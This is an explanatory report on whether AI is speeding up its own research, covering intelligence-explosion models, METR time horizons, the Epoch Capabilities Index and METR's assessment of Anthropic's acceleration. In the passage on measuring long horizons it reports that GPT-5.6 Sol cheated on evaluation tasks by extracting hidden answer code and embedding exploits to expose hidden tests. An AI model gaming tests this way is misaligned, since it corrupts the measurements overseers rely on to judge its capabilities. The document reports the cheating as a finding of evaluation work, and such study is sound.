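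Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and extra AI copies do not duplicate each other's work. If each doubling of research brings two doublings of efficiency, the second doubling of efficiency takes a little over four months and the third takes three. If each doubling of research brings only 0.83 doublings of efficiency, the second doubling of efficiency takes almost seven months and each later one takes longer still.

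In the evidence Forethought gathered, efficiency doubled about every 15 months in image recognition and every four to six months in translation. For language models, the computation needed for training halved about every eight months. The cost of running them halved every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a six-month doubling time for efficiency in both training and running models. In a survey of computer algorithms in general, however, nearly half of the types covered had barely improved in decades.

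Forethought compared these rates with the growth in research effort and estimated that each doubling of research brings between one and four doublings of efficiency, which favours acceleration. Other estimates are lower or less certain, with central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The computer vision figure comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which continued Forethought's work. Both that paper and Forethought's earlier study draw heavily on the same previous estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

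*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli published in October 2026, objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

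In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the overall speed, as in the example with 90 and 10 percent. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to be divided among them.

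Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. He combines the growth of the horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people were doing 40 percent of the research, a doubling would leave them with 16 percent. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

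That figure depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. A good scientist may need only an afternoon to choose a research question, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents did this badly. Tadepalli also assumes that the tasks in METR's tests, which mostly involve software, vary in length much as research tasks do.

The efficiency return is 1.07, much closer to the threshold, because efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the research workforce. It was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The published estimates of efficiency growth that he combined range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of all simulations, but this figure therefore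 mostly reflects disagreement about how fast efficiency grows, and he says it is not a probability.

He leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion harder than his results suggest, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one easier. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses the second kind of omission. He calls models in the style of Forethought's a "labour explosion", because the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its AI to make the researchers more intelligent. Tadepalli thinks the same simplification can make an explosion look too easy.

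### The time each round takes

Ord also considers how long one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

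This works only because each round takes half as long as the one before. If rounds have a minimum length, such as the three months of a large training run, growth cannot become infinite however much each round adds. Ord thinks such a limit is likely, because better methods can shorten training and experiments but probably not to nothing.

A limit on generation time would also make measurements hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory doubles its efficiency in every round and gradually shortens its rounds from a year to the limit of three months. Efficiency at first doubles each year, and its growth then speeds up until it reaches 16-fold a year and stays at that rate. Anyone who measured the total elasticity while the rounds were getting shorter would correctly find a value above 1, but could not tell from it that the acceleration was about to end.

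Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he accepts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence of an explosion. He suggests that laboratories report their generation times. He also warns against relying on time horizons, which Tadepalli uses, because a horizon could become infinite just because a model became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. Cunningham and colleagues agree that their condition can hold for a while and then fail. They consider even a temporary acceleration important, and use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite.

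The published conditions therefore answer somewhat different questions:

| | What has to be true | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Each doubling of research brings more than one doubling of efficiency | The period before AI does all the research |
| Whitfill and Wu | The same, if labour can easily replace computing power; if not, past ideas alone must make research accelerate | Differences in quality between researchers |
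| Cunningham and colleagues | The direct effect of past ideas and the loop through AI add up to more than 1 | How long the acceleration lasts |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | The returns for efficiency and for capability are both above 1 | Computing power for experiments |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | For infinite growth, the time for each round shrinks towards zero fast enough | Estimates of present values |

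None of these conditions marks the point at which AI progress becomes dangerously fast. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, a laboratory would still make a decade of progress every year.

An initial jump in the speed of progress matters a lot in all three cases of Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Suppose efficiency triples every year, and full automation then makes progress ten times as fast at the start. With a total elasticity of 1.2, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about four months. With a total elasticity of 1, it takes seven and a half months, and with 0.8, where progress slows from the first day, it takes about 16. The same gain would take more than six years at the old pace. If the ECI kept rising with efficiency as it has so far, a thousandfold gain would be worth about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude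 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

A laboratory could therefore fail to meet the condition and still change very quickly, provided that bottlenecks did not lower the elasticity much below 0.8 along the way. The initial tenfold speedup is also a strong assumption, because if even a tenth of the research stayed at its old speed, the overall speedup would remain below tenfold.

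## What the public measures of progress show

If AI were already making research much faster, new models should be improving faster too. Two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), cover enough years to test this. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect gradual progress cite both measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

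To calculate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because the agent has to succeed more often.

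A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

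Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The people METR times are new to each project, so someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner. Real work is usually messier, and agents do worse on it. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a coding benchmark's automatic tests.

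Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 4 hours.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly. The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

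Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent and a second unit raises it to 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

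Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon has come with a gain of about five points. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double in just under four months.

### Straight lines and bends

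METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. On the ECI, a straight line means models gain the same number of points each year. Either trend would be very fast progress, but it would not be accelerating.

If the line becomes steeper once and then stays straight, something, which could be a new training method, has raised the pace without causing further increases. Self-sustaining acceleration should make the line keep getting steeper. A flattening line would suggest that new ideas were getting harder to find faster than research effort was growing.

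These readings assume that equal distances on the chart represent equal progress, which may not be true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

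The line could also bend upwards without any increase in the speed of research. In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this. An AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough to work for several weeks might not need to learn much more to work for several months. One reader objected that a junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks cannot necessarily direct a project with a million lines of code.

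### How the choice of trend changes the forecast

METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, roughly a working month, takes 3.8 doublings, or about 11 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6, AI would reach that horizon in January 2027 or February 2028.

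The forecasts move further apart as the target gets longer. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes another 3.6 doublings, which would happen in November 2027 on the faster trend and January 2030 on the slower one.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster trend is likely to end, with progress slowing in 2026 or 2027. In its author's view, much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Laboratories could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it had become a large part. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend of doubling every seven months would have.

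The trend also depends on which success rate is used. A commenter on the post pointed out that the 80 percent horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50 percent horizon showed no clear slowdown. Todd proposed using the 80 percent figure for Mythos as a test. A result of about 6 hours would mean Anthropic had made six months of progress in two months. METR's chart later showed 4 hours, which is a large gain but falls short of Todd's threshold.

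### Why long horizons are hard to measure

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to measure it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks used to measure the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. Todd puts the longest task in the later version at 30 hours. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable because so few of the tasks are still difficult for the best models.

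Longer tasks are expensive to add. If METR timed ten people on a 167-hour task, it would have to pay for ten months of skilled work to get one more point on the chart.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

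| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last values differ by a factor of at least 24, which is more than 13 months of progress on the 89-day trend. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. But this can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three values robust, and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

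METR extended its tests in November and titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

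Those results suggest that longer horizons on checkable tasks do not automatically bring better research judgement.

### One index, two readings

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch found that progress on the ECI had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as older models. Epoch found the same pattern in METR's time horizons and in its own mathematics index.

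A comparison of the years before and after 2024 therefore shows an acceleration, and people who expect a fast takeoff tend to make that comparison. Sceptics tend to look only at the period since 2024, when the rise has been fairly steady. The gain of 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra fits that pattern.

The 2024 acceleration is poor evidence of self-improvement, because AI was not yet doing much AI research. Epoch attributes it to several simultaneous changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. It does show that new methods can double the pace of progress within a few months, which a forecaster extending the 2023 trend would have missed. The steady rise since 2024 is more relevant to self-improvement, because AI has taken over much more of the research since then.

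Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted the scores nearly as well as the straight line, so Epoch could not determine which shape was right or give a precise growth rate. Its fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow a model only five attempts, showed no acceleration. The three that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where laboratories can check answers automatically and train models for these tasks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

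### More automation at the same pace

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) cites the steady rise as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that if this help were starting a runaway process, progress should be accelerating as AI does more of the research. He sees no sign of such acceleration. AI did a much larger share of Anthropic's research in August 2026 than in March, but public ECI scores did not start to rise much faster.

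Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' most pessimistic figures imply a similar gap, but if their lower threshold is right, the loop would have to be only about two to four times stronger. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

His November essay adds data on the work that AI does inside companies. With an 80 percent success rate, AI could complete research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google, at about 6 hours, and 33 times longer for OpenAI, at about 9 hours.

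If both horizons grew equally fast, the 33-fold gap would delay a takeoff by only about 15 months, or five doublings at the 89-day rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. However, researchers choose which tasks to give an AI. If they give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its success rate could stay flat even as it becomes much more useful.

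Naam's argument also depends on the unit he plots. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point, which is not a fixed amount of capability, takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency or computation than the last, so gaining sixteen points a year would require a ninefold increase every year. That increase would curve steeply upwards on a linear axis, but the same progress plotted in ECI points is a straight line.

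This objection does not refute Naam's argument, because exponential growth at a constant rate is still not self-sustaining acceleration. The objection would be more damaging if points became harder to gain at the top of the scale, because research could then be speeding up even while scores rose in a straight line. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the scale comes from a statistical model, and nothing guarantees that its units stay equal.

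Another problem is that the graph's horizontal axis shows models' release dates. Work that AI did in August 2026 could hardly have contributed much to a model released at the start of September. Public scores also leave out companies' internal models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's assessment of Anthropic used three internal models better than any available to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but says that the internal models rule this out.

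A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it would only postpone the bend in the public line, but a growing delay could hide it completely. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model starts to gain 30 ECI points a year instead of 15, while the delay grows from nothing to six months over the same year. At the end of the year, the public gets the model that the laboratory had six months earlier, which is 15 points better than the one it had at the start. The public line still rises by 15 points that year, even though progress inside the laboratory has doubled.

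Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much came from AI.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

Counting actual discoveries can avoid the problems of benchmarks. In an August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, made with or without AI, from about January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in algorithms.

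Developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, though it credited AI with very few. These counts overstate the increase in danger because the more serious categories generally grew less. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used rose by 10 percent, while the number disclosed rose by 45 percent.

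In mathematics, researchers posted 377 new papers on combinatorics in January and 743 in July, but a paper need not contain an important result. METR checked five lists of famous open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three of the problems in 2026, which is too few to establish a trend. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about equations that Claude helped to disprove.

The results on algorithms are the most relevant to takeoff. METR followed seven long-running efforts, and none clearly sped up. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and no AI has contributed to those gains. In the NanoGPT contest, AI made five of the recorded improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. METR finds this puzzling because in January researchers used a simple model to beat the best known results on five optimisation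 problems at trivial cost.

METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities, AI may be better at that work, or the data on other fields may be too poor to show a change. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, in which case the public record would miss the discoveries that matter most for self-improvement.

The gains companies have announced are modest. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one of the main calculations in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. That calculation must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

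## What has been measured inside the laboratories

If a company keeps its best methods and models to itself, only someone with inside access can tell whether its research has sped up. The fullest account based on such access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become, internal surveys, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.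 METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's result depends partly on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because from then on it could help build the next one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

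The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choices METR made in fitting the trend. An index like this has to assume a distribution for the difficulty of its tasks. Other assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

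METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based partly on evidence METR could not publish. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The team did not fully agree, and METR attributes the estimate only to most of the people who worked on the project.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are compared. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would support Naam's view that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. But an industry-wide figure would exclude any acceleration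 in other companies' unreleased models.

METR had not expected to find a clear acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, which was not growing any faster. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR could not run the most informative experiment, which would take AI away from half of Anthropic's researchers for a year and compare them with the other half. Instead, its full analysis worked partly by elimination, estimating how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. METR is confident that computing power does not explain the acceleration, because the amount Anthropic used for training grew no faster than before. Steady growth can explain why progress continued at its old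 rate, but not why the rate rose.

The speed-up could have come from AI making Anthropic's researchers faster, from Anthropic hiring more of them, or from a few unusually valuable discoveries. Anthropic's employees did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

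METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 percent. The 80 percent figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain.

The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not of all its progress. If the company is improving its models at twice the old rate, other causes account for a fifth of the increase. Without AI the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about two-thirds faster. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same share means that AI makes progress less than a quarter faster. If the pace has doubled but AI's share is nearer half than 80 percent, AI makes progress about a third faster. All these figures are compatible with METR's stated uncertainty, but they have very different implications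 for a takeoff.

AI mostly produced this effect by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might soon change. METR therefore found that AI made a noticeable difference at Anthropic but lacked the full autonomy that the company's definition of recursive self-improvement requires.

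METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months. It found no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. This matters for Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence, which covers about the same period. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times in 11 weeks as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident that it has found them all.

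### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the possible bottlenecks, forecasts for future models and some of the intermediate measures behind the conclusions. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, which has the widest range of plausible answers, but not the evidence METR relied on more or the reasons for the 80 percent figure.

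METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it would have let people with different assumptions interpret it themselves, though it might not have ended the argument. As it is, METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made the work harder to check. In a defence that ETV Bharat prints in full, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

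Both of his reasons are plausible. If a laboratory has found out how to double its pace, its rivals would like to know how. But the same argument would justify redacting almost any important finding about acceleration, and it gets stronger as the findings get more dangerous. It also doesn't rule out showing the evidence to people who would keep it secret. Zvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the full report without the company's competitors seeing it.

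METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore can't confirm what Anthropic has said about its spending on safety.

### Objections to the finding

The timing looks convenient for Anthropic, because METR reported ten days after the company published its prospectus and shortly before the shares went on sale. Investors deciding whether Anthropic could use AI to build better AI heard from an outside organisation that it was already doing so.

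McCandlish answers that Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports a disclosure that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also reports METR's disclosure that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

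A company can choose when to invite an evaluator, and Anthropic already had internal figures suggesting a large acceleration. But Anthropic used its right to redact to remove much of the evidence that would have made the finding convincing, which would be odd if it wanted the assessment mainly as an advertisement. The timing is a reason to ask for that evidence, but it does not show that METR's number is too high.

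A second dispute concerns computing power. Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, reports that some sceptics thought spending on it was driving Anthropic's progress and growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Ball himself objected that METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training, not in that used to run Anthropic's AI researchers.

This is consistent with METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration, because running more copies of Claude is one way of using AI for research, but it affects whether the acceleration will continue. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running ten times as many agents of similar ability, another doubling might require far more than another tenfold increase, and the company's budget would set the limit. If it doubled its pace because each agent became a better researcher, later models could add to the gain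 without such an increase in spending. METR saw how much Anthropic had spent on running agents, which is some of the evidence needed to tell these cases apart, but the public doesn't have that evidence.

The scores may also exaggerate progress because they cover only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. A laboratory can train a model directly on gradable tasks. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its rate of progress on them while improving at the old rate in choosing research questions or running a long project. Its benchmarks are also close to saturation, which leaves fewer difficult questions that can show differences between the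 newest models.

METR itself lists these reasons why the estimate may be too high, and adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, more automation could speed up research again, and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work. There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. The evidence that its pace has doubled is weaker, and the evidence that AI will keep raising the pace is weakest.

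### The August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public figures with its private ones because it read both versions of the company's August 2026 risk report.

Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the statement on 14 August, along with the claim that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its products. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

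METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. This is strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic inflates this particular number, because the company gave the public a more modest impression than its private estimate of close to two, even with a stock market listing ahead.

But a company's interests can also lead it to understate its progress, since it has a reason to report that it is just below a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, includes an early-warning threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that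 those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's wording later moved closer to METR's. In an amended prospectus filed a few days before METR's report, and quoted by Hyperdimensional, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Based on METR's report and the policy, Cotra thought the company had already met it. The change from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" about two and a half months later could reflect real progress, greater caution about what to tell investors, or both.

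The comparison provides little evidence about predictions of superintelligence, because a company can understate its present pace and still be far too confident about where that pace will lead. It also provides no evidence about OpenAI, Meta or xAI, whose internal estimates METR did not examine in this assessment.

### How much faster employees think they are

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026 as they would have been without AI. According to the Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

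METR had reason to be cautious, because it had tested such estimates itself. In 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they put the saving at 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

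This means the developers took 119 minutes with AI on a job that takes 100 minutes without it, and thought they had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by about half. An error of the same size would turn a true gain of eight times into a reported gain of 12, so it could not by itself account for the Slack poll results. But the error may now be much larger, because someone who has used AI for every task for a year has no recent experience of working without it and has to guess at the comparison. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so its finding that AI slowed people down is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

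The gap between 12 and two probably exists mostly because a company's progress doesn't speed up as much as one person's work. An engineer can prepare an experiment 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for the machines to run it. Running more experiments also doesn't produce proportionally more good results. Cotra's extrapolation reconciles the two figures with the assumption that doubling progress takes about ten times the effective labour.

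People can also get faster without producing proportionally more value. If an engineer writes 12 test programs in the time that one used to take, but only three were worth writing, the engineer works 12 times as fast but produces only about three times as much value. METR (2026) therefore designed a survey that asks about speed and value separately. METR defends surveys as "flawed but useful" because they are cheap and can cover questions that would be very hard to study otherwise, but it warns that people answer complex numerical questions badly.

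In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review criticized the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

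Outsiders have also criticized the surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported in the spring. Redwood, which studies AI safety, wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked and how long respondents had spent answering. It suggested that Anthropic either explain how much weight it gave the survey or leave such results out. The rest of the title says that its author would then "radically shorten" his timelines. A fourfold gain would be important if it were real, but the figure is of little use without the survey question.

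Anthropic counted the code its contributors merged and reported eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), at METR, worked out what this implied for research. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output per researcher. A simple calculation shows why. If code and all other work matter equally, and researchers do as much of the other work as before, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

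Kwa assumes that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold and the gain in the example falls to a factor of two. Researchers may also use AI to write code for things that were never worth an engineer's time. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. His figure also concerns how much each researcher produces, which is not a direct measure of how fast the models improve.

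### Work that AI leads

Laboratories have begun to report how much research AI can carry out with little help. In Anthropic's automation index, the best-known of these measures, the share of the company's research that Claude "leads" rose from 1 to 26 percent.

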